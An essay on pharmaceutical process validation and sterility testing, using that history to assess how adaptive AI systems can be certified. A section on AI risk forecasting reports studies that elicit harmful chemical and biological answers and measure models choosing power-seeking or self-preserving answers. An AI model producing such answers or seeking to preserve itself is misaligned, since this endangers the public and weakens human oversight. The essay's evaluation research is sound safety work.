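# What the history of pharmaceutical process validation teaches about certifying adaptive systems

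## What process validation is and what counts as an adaptive system

Process validation means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process consistently delivers product that meets its requirements. Drug makers in the United States have had to do it since the late 1970s. Testing a few samples can't establish the quality of a large batch, so the maker has to show that its process is sound and then keep it sound. Developers of artificial intelligence have a related problem, because they test a system before release and afterwards the system or the world around it changes. Whether drug makers' methods can help them depends on what those methods establish.

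### Batches, specifications and the law

Drug makers produce medicines in batches. *§ 210.3 Definitions*, in the online edition of the US federal code (eCFR), defines a batch as a specific quantity that is produced under a single manufacturing order and intended to have uniform character and quality within set limits. These limits are written in a specification, which lists measurable properties and the values the product must meet. For an injectable antibiotic, the list might include potency, acidity and sterility. A property that affects whether the product is fit for use is called a quality attribute. A laboratory tests samples against the specification, and the maker's quality unit, the department with authority over release, approves or rejects the batch.

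*Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a page for the general public from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a maker that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Testing uses tablets up, so most of the batch has to reach patients untested. The law therefore also regulates manufacturing, through good manufacturing practice (GMP), the set of legally required rules for how firms make, control and document medicines. These rules cover buildings, calibration, staff training and record-keeping. A drug made in violation of them is legally "adulterated", even if there is nothing wrong with it, and FDA can ask a court to seize it without direct evidence of any defect. This follows from the sampling problem, because if tests can't establish that the batch is good, a maker without a controlled process has no grounds for saying that it is.

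The rules consist of statutes, regulations and guidance, which differ in legal force. The relevant statute is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed in 1938. FDA's training course on its laws traces the act to a medicine containing a toxic solvent that killed more than 100 people. Under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the current act, a drug is adulterated if its manufacture does not conform to "current good manufacturing practice". FDA issues regulations under the statute, and these have the force of law. Those for finished medicines are parts 210 and 211 of title 21 of the federal code. FDA also issues guidance, which *Guidance Documents & Regulatory Information by Topic* describes as the agency's current thinking, binding on neither FDA nor the public. A firm may use an approach other than the one in the guidance if it still satisfies the statute and the regulations.

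Section 211.110(a) makes validation a binding duty, requiring manufacturers to "validate the performance" of any process that may cause variability in the product, but how they do so is mostly a matter of guidance. FDA defended this division in the preamble to its 1978 regulations, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, after manufacturers complained of rigid standards. The commissioner replied that, with few exceptions, the regulations describe "what" a firm must accomplish and leave it great latitude in "how". The preamble also explains that a practice counts as "current" once experience in the industry has shown it to be feasible and valuable, even if most firms don't yet follow it. The legal standard can therefore rise with the state of the art without a new vote in Congress.

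### The 1987 and 2011 definitions

FDA issued its *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) in response to several firms that had asked what it expected of them. The guideline defines validation as establishing "documented evidence" that gives "a high degree of assurance" that "a specific process" will keep making a product that meets its "pre-determined specifications" and quality characteristics.

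The evidence is documented, so an inspector can check it years later. The specifications are predetermined, so the maker can't look at the results first and then decide what counts as a pass. The evidence also belongs to one specific process, and FDA warned of an "inherent danger" in relying on apparent similarities between products, processes or equipment. FDA also wanted makers to test under "worst case" conditions, meaning the upper and lower processing limits and whatever circumstances were most likely to cause a failure.

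FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) replaced the guideline. Validation is now the "collection and evaluation of data", running from the design of the process through commercial production, that gives "scientific evidence" of a process able to deliver quality product consistently. FDA divides the work into three stages:

- In process design, the maker defines the commercial process from what it learned during development and scale-up.
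- In process qualification, the maker confirms that the design works reproducibly, using suitable equipment and qualification runs, which are commercial-scale batches made under a written protocol with extra testing.
- In continued process verification, the maker collects and analyses data throughout routine production to check that the process remains in a state of control.

FDA treats "state of control" as another name for the validated state, in which the process still runs as it did when the maker gathered its evidence.

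The main change is when validation ends. Under the 1987 scheme, a maker typically validated a process, sold the product, and revalidated the process when something changed, such as the equipment, the formula or the supplier of a raw material. Under the 2011 scheme, validation continues for as long as the process runs. The 1987 guideline did already recommend measurements fine enough to show a process "slipping out of control", and FDA describes the newer text as consistent with the older principles. But retesting after known changes does little about changes that nobody noticed, and FDA now says explicitly that a process is likely to meet sources of variation that its designers never saw.

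FDA also put more emphasis on understanding the process. It asks manufacturers to find the sources of variation and control them in proportion to the risk, and it warns that qualification without this understanding may not give adequate assurance. In return, it is slightly more willing to count credible experience with sufficiently similar products and processes. FDA's definition no longer mentions predetermined specifications, but the regulations still require every batch to meet them. The European Union's definition, which FDA has quoted in its own slides, includes both "documented evidence" and "predetermined specifications".

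*FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), by a team from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry association, reports that adoption of the three-stage approach varies widely between sectors and markets.

The two definitions belong to a longer sequence, for which ISPE's *Computers & Data Integrity in Drug Manufacturing* supplies many of the dates:

- 1976: FDA proposes a rewrite of its GMP regulations, first issued in 1963, and separate rules for large-volume injections, a few years after contaminated infusions had killed hospital patients.
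- 1978: FDA issues the final regulations, which include the duty to validate and the first US rules on computers in drug manufacture.
- 1983: FDA publishes the "Blue Book", a guide for inspectors of computerized systems.
- 1987: FDA publishes its process validation guideline.
- 1991: A British forum of industry members and officials forms; its GAMP guides will sort software by how much validation it needs.
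- 1992: The European Union adds Annex 11, on computerized systems, to its GMP guide.
- 1997: FDA issues Part 11, its rules for electronic records and signatures.
- 2004: FDA issues guidance on process analytical technology (PAT), the practice of measuring material during manufacture and using the measurements to control the process.
- 2005: ICH, the international body that harmonizes drug rules, has guidelines in place on development (Q8) and risk management (Q9).
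- 2008: ICH adds a guideline on quality systems (Q10), and FDA circulates a draft of its new guidance, FDA's *Process Validation* (2008).
- 2011: FDA issues the final version, and the European Union updates Annex 11.

### Four kinds of adaptation on one inspection line

People call very different systems "adaptive", and evidence that is good enough for one may be nearly worthless for another. An imaginary factory that fills glass vials with an injectable drug helps to distinguish these systems. A camera photographs every vial, and software uses the picture to accept the vial or reject it for a crack, a badly seated stopper or a floating particle. Before using the system, the factory tested it on vials with known defects.

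Suppose first that only the lighting changes. The lamp dims with age, so a sensor reads the brightness of a white tile beside the line. A rule raises the lamp's current in proportion to the shortfall in brightness, up to a ceiling, and the power supply makes the adjustment. The sensor, rule and power supply form a control loop. The current differs from month to month, but engineers wrote the rule, know the range, and can test the camera at both ends of it. Drug regulators are comfortable with processes that adjust their settings under a fixed rule. FDA wrote in 2011 that PAT systems with such loops can give more control than systems without them, and it told manufacturers to focus their design and qualification work on the measurement system and the loop. Under FDA's instructions to inspectors, *CPG Sec. 490.100 Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products*, a firm that monitors and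 adjusts every batch with validated measurements may not need several qualification runs before its first sale.

Suppose the factory replaces its hand-written image rules with a neural network trained on labelled photographs of good and bad vials, and fixes the network's parameters before use. This is a frozen model. *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft on AI in drug manufacture from the European Union and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of drug inspectorates, calls such a model static. It doesn't adapt in use, but it belongs in the comparison because its surroundings can change. The factory might switch to a glass supplier whose vials have a faint tint, or the cover over the lamp might yellow. The model may then miss twice as many cracks, even though its parameters haven't changed since the test. Such a gradual change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, is called drift.

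The factory's engineers might respond by retraining the model every quarter. They add recent photographs, train a new version, test it on vials that they kept out of the training, and install it if it passes. This is a periodically updated model. It is frozen between installations, so each version can have its own evidence. But evidence for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. Version 8 may catch more cracks than version 7 and still miss some particles that version 7 caught, and an average score would not show the loss. So every quarter someone has to answer the old revalidation question of how much of the original testing to repeat.

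A continuously learning model has no such schedule. Whenever an operator overrules the camera, the system immediately adjusts its parameters. By evening the factory is running a model that nobody has tested, and two lines that started with identical software are running different models because different people staffed them. If a tired night shift passes parts with hairline cracks, the model learns to accept such parts. The factory can test changes before they take effect only by holding them back, which would make this a periodically updated model.

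The control loop and the continuously learning model are formally alike, since both follow a fixed rule for changing numbers, but they differ in what engineers can test beforehand. The lamp current is one number between two known limits, and the sensor shows at once whether an adjustment worked. A neural network may have millions of parameters, so no test can cover every state it could reach, and the operator's corrections can be wrong. A learning system with few parameters, tight limits and a trustworthy measure of success would be much closer to the lamp. The difference is one of degree, and most of the interesting cases for regulation probably fall between these two examples.

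### What certifying means

The manufacturer attests that a process is valid, and FDA issues no certificate of its own. The manufacturer's quality unit approves the protocol before the qualification runs begin and the report afterwards, and FDA expects each manufacturer to judge for itself whether it understands the process well enough to start selling. FDA inspects that evidence. If the evidence is poor, its inspectors can recommend withholding approval of the drug, and the agency can go to court to seize batches or make the firm stop. Approval of a new drug doesn't by itself show that its process is valid, because FDA may approve the drug before the qualification runs are complete, though the manufacturer must normally finish them before it ships anything.

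The manufacturer attests to a fairly narrow claim. In the vial factory, it would be that this camera, with this lamp and software, at this line speed, rejects the listed defects at the rate its specification requires. The claim doesn't cover a differently shaped vial or a defect that nobody thought to list.

A manufacturer's claim that a process is validated has no expiry date and holds for as long as the process stays in the validated state. FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for keeping it there "even as materials, equipment, production environment, personnel, and manufacturing procedures change". Certifying, in this sense, means making a claim about one described process that inspectors can check and the manufacturer must continue to justify.

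Validation evidence always comes from past production, but the factory needs it to hold for the vials it makes next month. For the lamp, the factory can rely on the rule and its tested range. For a frozen model, it relies on the model's parameters and on an assumption that future vials will resemble the ones in the test. If the model is updated periodically, the parameters change too, so the factory has to rely on its procedure for retraining and release. If the model learns continuously, the factory has only the learning algorithm and whatever limits it has set around it. Anyone proposing to certify an AI system faces the same question of what must stay fixed for today's evidence to remain valid.

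## Contaminated infusions and the limits of testing samples

The duty to validate grew out of infections that hospital patients caught from intravenous infusions in the early 1970s. An infusion is a sterile fluid, often sugar (dextrose) in water, that drips into a vein from a bottle. Manufacturers filled and sealed the bottles, heated them in an autoclave (a pressurized steam chamber), and tested a few from each lot for living microbes. Contaminated bottles still reached patients, partly because of faults in particular factories and partly because testing a few bottles from any lot can't reveal a low rate of contamination.

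### The Abbott outbreak of 1970–71

Abbott Laboratories made about 45% of the intravenous fluid sold in the United States. Around March 1970 it began to phase in a new screw cap. The old cap's liner included a disc of natural red rubber, which happened to contain a substance that inhibits bacteria. The new liner was a synthetic elastomer that lacked this protection.

Bennett, Anderson and colleagues (1975), in *Nationwide epidemic of septicemia caused by contaminated intravenous products*, worked out that bacteria entered the bottle caps after autoclaving. As a cap cooled, it drew moisture through the gaps in its screw threads deep into its interior. The moisture carried bacteria that had flourished on sugar solution spilled around the manufacturing plants. Two species, *Enterobacter cloacae* and *Enterobacter agglomerans*, were especially dangerous because they can multiply in sugar solutions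 that stop most other bacteria from growing. A nurse could wash the bacteria into the fluid by unscrewing the cap to add a drug, putting it back and turning the bottle over to mix the contents. The Center for Disease Control's *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971) reports that rough handling of contaminated caps transferred bacteria to the fluid in about a quarter of its laboratory trials.

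In October 1970, a hospital told CDC that five patients had developed septicemia (blood poisoning) while receiving Abbott's fluids. Other hospitals reported more cases. According to a 1976 report on infusion recalls by GAO, the audit office of Congress, FDA examined the sterility testing procedures and control records at both Abbott plants in January 1971 and found no deficiencies. CDC had also been collecting infection reports from a network of hospitals. Goldmann, Dixon and colleagues reviewed these reports in 1978 and concluded that they had been good enough to reveal the outbreak in 1970, but nobody had noticed it.

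On 13 March 1971 FDA and CDC told hospitals to open each bottle only where they would use it and never to put a cap back. The agencies held off on a full recall because they weren't sure other manufacturers could supply enough fluid. Infections continued, and on 22 March FDA asked Abbott to recall all 105 of its products with screw caps. Hospitals had reported infections in 405 patients by the end of the month, and none of those patients had fallen ill after the recall.

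The main study, *Nationwide epidemic of septicemia caused by contaminated intravenous products* (Rhame, Mackel and colleagues, 1976), covered 378 patients in 25 hospitals. About 10% of these patients died while infected or soon afterwards. National estimates ranged from 2,000 to 8,000 infections. CDC's laboratory cultured fluid from 1,825 one-litre bottles and found the outbreak strains in 13 (0.7%).

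FDA's inspectors returned to Abbott's North Carolina plant in March 1971 and this time reported many problems. The water that cooled the sterilized bottles had repeatedly exceeded the plant's own limit for bacteria. Abbott had also taken its samples for sterility testing straight after sterilization, before several other production steps, so the samples couldn't show contamination from those steps. GAO printed Abbott's rebuttal, which pointed out that FDA had just completed nearly a year of intensive inspections of the plant and had praised its practices in a letter that January. Federal prosecutors charged Abbott and five of its officials in 1973 but later dropped those charges. Abbott pleaded no contest to one misdemeanor, and the court fined it $1,000.

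### Other contaminated infusions

GAO found that manufacturers recalled 608 infusion and similar products between July 1965 and November 1975, mostly because of contamination. Hospitals associated 54 deaths and 410 injuries with the contaminated products. Fifty of those deaths were associated with products in Abbott's 1971 recall. FDA officials cautioned that "associated" did not mean "caused". Hospital staff can also contaminate a bottle, and even when the same unusual microbe appeared in both the patient and the bottle, officials could not always tell where it had come from. Abbott objected that investigators had gathered much of the data on its products by telephone and had rarely consulted the patient's doctor.

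Four of the deaths involved fluids from Cutter Laboratories. In September 1972 Cutter had introduced a new sterilization cycle that exposed the bottles and stoppers to larger pressure changes, especially while water sprays cooled them. FDA inspectors found in March 1973 that the firm had not proved the new cycle effective and had set no microbiological standard for the cooling water. CDC suspected that small amounts of contaminated water were entering the bottles through fine cracks or around the stopper.

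Five patients at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth, England, died in March 1972 after receiving dextrose solution from Evans Medical. The Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport Incident 50 years on* explains that the autoclave had failed to sterilize the bottles on its lower shelf, but the company had taken its test samples only from the top shelf. The bottles then sat for eleven months. In *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973) found that bacteria in this fluid could reach about ten million per millilitre within three weeks at room temperature. The MP David Owen told Parliament that the company had sent out 666 bottles from the affected part of the batch (Hansard, 1972). Investigators had traced only 155 of them, and a third of those were contaminated.

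### What a clean sample can show

Suppose a fraction *p* of the bottles in a large lot is contaminated, and a laboratory tests *n* bottles chosen at random. Each bottle is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are clean and the laboratory misses the problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the bottles are contaminated and the laboratory tests 10, the chance of missing the problem is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

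The official test was even less sensitive than this. When CDC reprinted its 1971 report in 1997, former investigators of the outbreak wrote in an accompanying note that the two-step test in the *United States Pharmacopeia*, the official book of drug standards, missed 98% of lots contaminated at a 1% rate. Because a laboratory can contaminate a test bottle by accident, a two-step test rejects a lot only if growth appears in both a first sample and a retest. The investigators gave no sample sizes, but a first sample of 10 bottles and a retest of 20 more would account for the figure. At a 1% rate, the first sample would show growth about 9.6% of the time and the retest about 18.2% of the time, so the test would reject about 1.7% of lots (0.096 × 0.182 ≈ 0.017) and pass about 98.3%. At the 0.7% rate that CDC found in Abbott's bottles, it would pass about 99%.

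A laboratory can also work backwards from a clean sample to the contamination rates it rules out. By convention, these are the rates that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*. The upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table gives exact figures.

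| Contamination rate | Chance that 10 bottles are all clean | Chance of passing a 10-then-20 test | Clean bottles needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 43% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99.98% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | over 99.9999% | about 3 million |

To show a contamination rate below one in a million, a manufacturer would have to open and destroy about three million bottles and find every one clean. This would fail in practice, because if laboratory staff accidentally contaminated one test in a thousand, about 3,000 clean bottles would test positive.

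The formula also assumes that the laboratory picks its bottles at random. If a third of the Devonport bottles were contaminated, as the traced ones suggest, a random sample of 10 would have had a (2/3)¹⁰ chance of missing the problem, or less than 2%. Sampling from the top shelf was certain to miss it, so a larger sample from there wouldn't have helped Evans Medical. Taking more samples straight from the autoclave also wouldn't have revealed what happened later to Abbott's caps.

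### How heat kills microbes, and how engineers use it

A calculation based on how microbes die replaced sampling. In 1908 the bacteriologist Harriet Chick published work showing that when a uniform culture of one strain of bacteria is under a lethal stress, the same fraction of the survivors dies each minute, so the logarithm of their number falls in a straight line. *Scottish Health Technical Memorandum 2010* (NHS in Scotland, 1999), a guide for people who run hospital sterilizers, explains how engineers use this relationship.

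They describe the slope of the line by its D-value, the number of minutes at a stated temperature that kills 90% of the microbes. If a bottle starts with *N₀* microbes, the expected number after *t* minutes is *N₀* × 10^(−*t*/D). A million spores (the dormant, heat-resistant form of some bacteria) become 100,000 after one D-value and a single spore after six. After seven, the expected number is 0.1, or one live spore in every ten bottles. After twelve, it is 10⁻⁶, or one in every million bottles. European standards treat a product as sterile at this level, which the industry calls a sterility assurance level of 10⁻⁶.

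Real bottles warm up and cool down slowly, and microbes die during those phases too. To include these deaths, engineers use the z-value, the change in temperature that changes the D-value tenfold. They usually assume 10°C, the figure for the very resistant spores of *Bacillus stearothermophilus*. A minute at 111°C then counts as a tenth of a minute at 121°C, and a minute at 131°C counts as ten. A minute at temperature *T* counts as 10^((*T* − 121)/10) minutes. Adding up these minutes over the whole cycle gives F₀, the equivalent number of minutes at 121°C.

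The Scottish guide charts a cycle at the coolest point in a load. The controller starts cooling once F₀ reaches 9, and the bottle gains about 3 more while it cools, for a total of 11.99. Suppose the bottle began with a million spores whose D-value at 121°C is one minute. Twelve equivalent minutes give twelve tenfold reductions, from 10⁶ to 10⁻⁶, and the cycle meets the standard. If the D-value is two minutes instead, the same cycle gives only six reductions and leaves an average of one live spore per bottle, a million times the estimate.

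Makers allow for this by assuming more and tougher microbes than a real bottle is likely to contain. Gentler cycles have less margin. The *British Pharmacopoeia* generally accepts an F₀ of 8, which at a D-value of one minute gives eight tenfold reductions. That reaches 10⁻⁶ only if the bottle starts with no more than 100 microbes, so a maker using such a cycle must also know how contaminated its product is before sterilization.

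They can check the calculation with biological indicators, which are strips or bottles that carry a known number of resistant spores. If a product contains 100 microbes per bottle with a D-value of half a minute, getting from 10² to 10⁻⁶ takes eight reductions, or four minutes. An indicator with 1,000 spores and a D-value of one minute needs the same four minutes to get from 10³ to 10⁻¹. A cycle that leaves growth in only about one in ten of these indicators, which the maker can observe, should therefore leave a live microbe in only one in a million bottles of product, which the maker can only calculate. *Use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids* describes the routine at one site, where staff used temperature recordings to find the coldest parts of the autoclave, put two bottles of spores there, then incubated them for seven days and looked for growth.

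This is still an extrapolation, because nobody counts survivors at one in a million. The NHS in Scotland warns that D-values apply only while the line is straight, including in the region nobody can observe. Some experimental curves begin with a shoulder, where few microbes die. Others end in a tail, where a few highly resistant microbes survive for a long time, as can happen when a population contains a mix of strains. The reasons for trusting the line are many experiments, a plausible mechanism (spore death behaves like a simple chemical reaction) and cautious starting assumptions.

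The law also covers only what heat does to the microbes it reaches. At Devonport the heat didn't reach the lower shelf, and at Abbott the bacteria got in after the heating. So a maker who relies on the calculation also has to study the whole process, to show that every bottle receives the planned dose and that the closure then keeps microbes out.

### From sterilizers to a general duty

Little of this science was new. Researchers had proposed the twelve-reduction standard for canned food in 1922. But in the 1970s FDA began to demand evidence that each process achieved what its maker assumed. Accounts usually credit Ted Byers and Bud Loftus, two officials in the compliance office of FDA's Bureau of Drugs, with introducing process validation to the industry. Manufacturers at first thought it applied only to infusions, but FDA soon extended it to other medicines.

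In May and June 1973 FDA inspected all ten US plants that made these fluids. Afterwards it wanted manufacturers to develop adequate sterilization cycles, control the bacteria in cooling water, and treat each autoclave load as a separate lot, so that every bottle in a lot would get the same treatment. In 1976 FDA proposed separate rules for infusions, Part 212, which included formal requirements for validating and monitoring critical steps such as sterilization. It eventually withdrew the proposal, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology (2018).

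### Forecasting rare AI failures

The rule of three also applies to AI systems. If a language model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen test prompts, its developer can rule out only failure rates above about one in a thousand. A widely used model receives billions of prompts a day. To claim a much lower failure rate, the developer needs a consistent relationship between the failures it can measure and the ones it can't.

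Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A prompt that fails to produce a harmful answer once may still produce one occasionally. The team call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and they estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence. This gives every test prompt a number, even if no harmful answer appears.

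They then convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log *p* for the worst prompt by a constant. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³, so the exponent has halved. The method then predicts 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, for the worst in 10,000, and about 18% for the worst in 100,000.

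For the main test, the team had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In another test, the team varied a model's instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error there was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

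The method extends a straight line on a logarithmic plot past the last observation, as is done for the killing of microbes. Instead of the killing law, it relies on an assumption about how the very highest scores are distributed. A theorem in extreme value theory implies that the maxima of many kinds of data approach one of three distributions, and the straight line is right for only one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it is much weaker support than a measured mechanism. They tested the method over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

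Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the assumption into two parts. The tail must stay straight up to the number of prompts in deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will produce the highest scores. They tried the forecast on real users' prompts labelled "toxic", scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. A likely reason the earlier results differed is that Jones and colleagues generated each set of prompts from a single instruction, while real users' prompts are more varied. A rare kind of prompt missing from the test set is like the lower shelf at Devonport, because analysing the other prompts will not reveal it.

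Their remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment results from the test results. In an artificial game in which a model must keep a password secret, this cut the average squared error about sixtyfold and also lowered the worst-case risk. Drug makers do something similar when they redesign a process so that their evidence about it will be reliable. But the training can only use prompts the developer has collected, so it probably protects less against kinds of prompt nobody has thought of.

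*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one given prompt. That chance is often small but not zero. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when they sampled 10,000 replies to each. To reduce the sampling needed, the researchers alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would only have ruled out rates above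 0.6%.

This is the closest AI counterpart to a biological indicator, since it makes a rare event common and then uses the result to estimate the original rate. The conversion is firmer than the one for spores in one respect, because the team can calculate both models' probabilities for any given answer. However, the altered model still has to produce the kinds of harmful answer that the original would. Innocent rewordings of a prompt also changed the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk for another. To cover prompts they had not tested, Angell and colleagues returned to extreme value theory, which requires assumptions about the tail.

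An autoclave operator can also reduce the risk by a known amount by heating the load longer, and can reuse a resistant spore's D-value for every load run under the same conditions. An AI developer who extends a line through the highest scores is only estimating a risk, and would have to measure the line's slope again after every update because it applies to only one model.

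## Qualification runs and the three-batch convention

An autoclave operator can rely on a law about how heat kills microbes, but no such law covers mixing a powder or filling a vial, so a manufacturer has to run those processes at full scale to see whether they work. For decades most manufacturers stopped after three good batches. Three batches are very weak statistical evidence, so the practice is defensible only if the manufacturer already knows a good deal about the process. Developers who test an AI model before release can run far more trials, but they usually know much less about what they are testing.

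### From installation to the final report

Suppose the vial factory buys a machine that must put between 9.8 and 10.2 millilitres of drug solution into every vial. In installation qualification, engineers check that the supplier sent the right machine, made of the right materials, and that it is connected and calibrated correctly. In operational qualification, they run it across its working range, perhaps with water in place of the drug. They try the slowest and fastest speeds, stop and restart it, and confirm that it holds its settings for the length of a production run. In performance qualification, the factory's regular staff use it to make commercial-scale batches of the drug. If one of those batches is underfilled, the engineers already know that the machine's pump works and can look elsewhere for the cause.

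FDA's 1987 guideline counted the operating tests as part of installation qualification. The agency's 2011 guidance drops the traditional names, although the consulting firm NSF-DBA notes that it covers the same work. In both documents, FDA wants evidence that equipment suits its particular use. The 1987 guideline gives the example of a firm that made a skin medicine with water from a deionizer and relied on the machine's indicator to show when it needed servicing. The indicator measured conductivity, so it did not detect the bacteria growing in the deionizer, and a disease-causing microbe got into the product.

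Before making the performance batches, the manufacturer writes a protocol. FDA recommends that it list the operating conditions, the samples to take, the tests, the statistical methods and the results that count as a pass. A protocol for the filling machine might require staff to weigh five vials from every needle every ten minutes. FDA's *Oral Solid Dosage Forms Pre/Post Approval Issues* (1994), a guide for inspectors, warns about firms that use the same development runs to set their specifications and to show that the process meets them.

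The 1987 guideline also asked for runs under worst-case conditions, which here might mean the highest speed, the thickest solution the recipe allows and a nearly empty tank. By 2011 FDA wanted the usual staff to make the qualification batches under normal conditions. Manufacturers could explore most of the extremes in smaller experiments and equipment tests, and FDA did not generally expect them to push a process until it failed.

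If a needle clogs during the second batch, the factory needs a documented scientific reason to exclude those vials, or any other data, from its analysis. The quality unit must approve any departure from the protocol before staff make it. The final report covers the planned results, the clogged needle and anything else unexpected. It must state clearly whether the process is in a state of control and, if it isn't, what remains to be done.

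The manufacturer normally finishes all this before selling anything. FDA's *Process Validation Requirements for Drug Products and Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients* allows exceptions for some drugs for rare diseases, where several batches would be more than patients need, and for some radioactive drugs that expire quickly. In these cases the manufacturer may sell each batch as it passes, but it must justify doing so, have adequate controls and tests for every batch, and be ready to respond quickly to signs of trouble.

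These steps rest on the 1978 regulations, which require written production procedures, recorded justifications for departing from them, and validation of any sterilization process. They also require manufacturers to base their limits for half-finished material on the past average and variability of the process, using statistics "where appropriate". That phrase was a concession by FDA's commissioner to some manufacturers, who had complained that neither the industry nor FDA understood the statistical methods well. The commissioner still encouraged firms to analyse the variation between batches once they had made enough of them.

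### How three became the usual number

The same disagreement returned over the draft validation guideline that FDA circulated in 1983 and again in 1984. James Agalloco, a consultant who had worked for three large drug firms, described the dispute in *Risk-Based Thinking in Process Validation* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2011). The draft asked for three performance qualification runs, but some firms wanted two, arguing that a single repeat was enough to show that a process was reproducible. The trade association that later became the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America was preparing a joint response, and its committee tried to satisfy everyone by proposing to replace the number with "a statistically significant number of batches".

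Companies that already made three or more batches objected almost immediately. Three batches were far too few for statistical significance, so the new wording could have committed them to making many more. The members quickly agreed to accept three, and their comments to FDA did not mention the number of runs. According to Agalloco, they acknowledged among themselves that the statistical wording was scientifically better.

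His account doesn't explain why the final 1987 guideline doesn't require three runs, even though the industry didn't contest them. FDA asked only for "a sufficient number of replicate process runs" to demonstrate reproducibility and measure the variability between runs accurately. The number three appears in a footnote, which quotes a 1981 industry guideline that called for at least three successful runs when sterilizing medical devices with ethylene oxide gas. FDA cited it as an example, beside a sentence advising firms to base the number of runs on how much their equipment varied.

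Seven years later FDA told its inspectors, "At least three batches are needed to demonstrate consistency." The European Union's validation annex also specified three consecutive batches when FDA issued its 2011 guidance. In its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations*, FDA now says that neither its regulations nor its policy sets a minimum number of batches, and acknowledges that the wording of its past guidance helped spread the idea of three batches.

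### What three good batches show

A process that spoils one batch in five will still produce three good batches in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one that spoils half its batches on average will still pass one time in eight. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier for infusion bottles, three successes rule out only failure rates above about 63%. To bring that bound below 5%, the manufacturer needs 59 successes in a row.

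Even these figures assume that the batches are independent. Three batches made in the same two weeks may share a delivery of raw material, a crew and a season, so their results can agree closely and still be weak evidence about production a year later.

A manufacturer can learn more from each batch's measurements than from whether the batch passed. *Determining the Number of Process Performance Qualification Batches Using Statistical Tools*, an ISPE discussion paper by Breen, Ayyala Somayajula and colleagues, describes how to use tolerance intervals. The manufacturer takes the average result of its batches and adds and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation, chosen to give 95% confidence that the interval contains at least 95% of future batches. If the whole interval lies within the specification, the process passes.

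Suppose a drug's potency must be between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount, and the batches average 100% with a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten batches, the tolerance interval extends about 3.4 standard deviations either side of the average, from 93% to 107%, so the process passes. Three batches give a poor estimate of the spread, so the interval extends about 10 standard deviations either side, from 80% to 120%, and the same process fails. Three batches would pass only if their standard deviation were below about 1 point.

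Ten measured batches can therefore support a claim that would take 59 batches scored as pass or fail. This smaller number depends on assuming that the process is stable and that its results follow a bell curve, and ten batches are too few to test either assumption well. A cruder method that doesn't assume a bell curve uses the range of results so far. With *n* comparable batches, the chance that the next result falls between the lowest and highest is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). After three batches, the fourth has a one-half chance of falling outside their range.

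### Counting what the manufacturer already knows

Manufacturers reply that they already know something about the process when they make qualification batches. By then, they have usually made smaller batches, varied the settings in experiments and supplied clinical trials. Bayesian statistics can take this experience into account by starting with an estimate based on past evidence and updating it with each new result.

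In the version that Breen and colleagues describe, two numbers, *a* and *b*, represent the manufacturer's beliefs before the runs and act like counts of good and failed batches. A manufacturer with no relevant experience can set both to 1, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. Each good batch adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. The estimated chance that the next batch will pass is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

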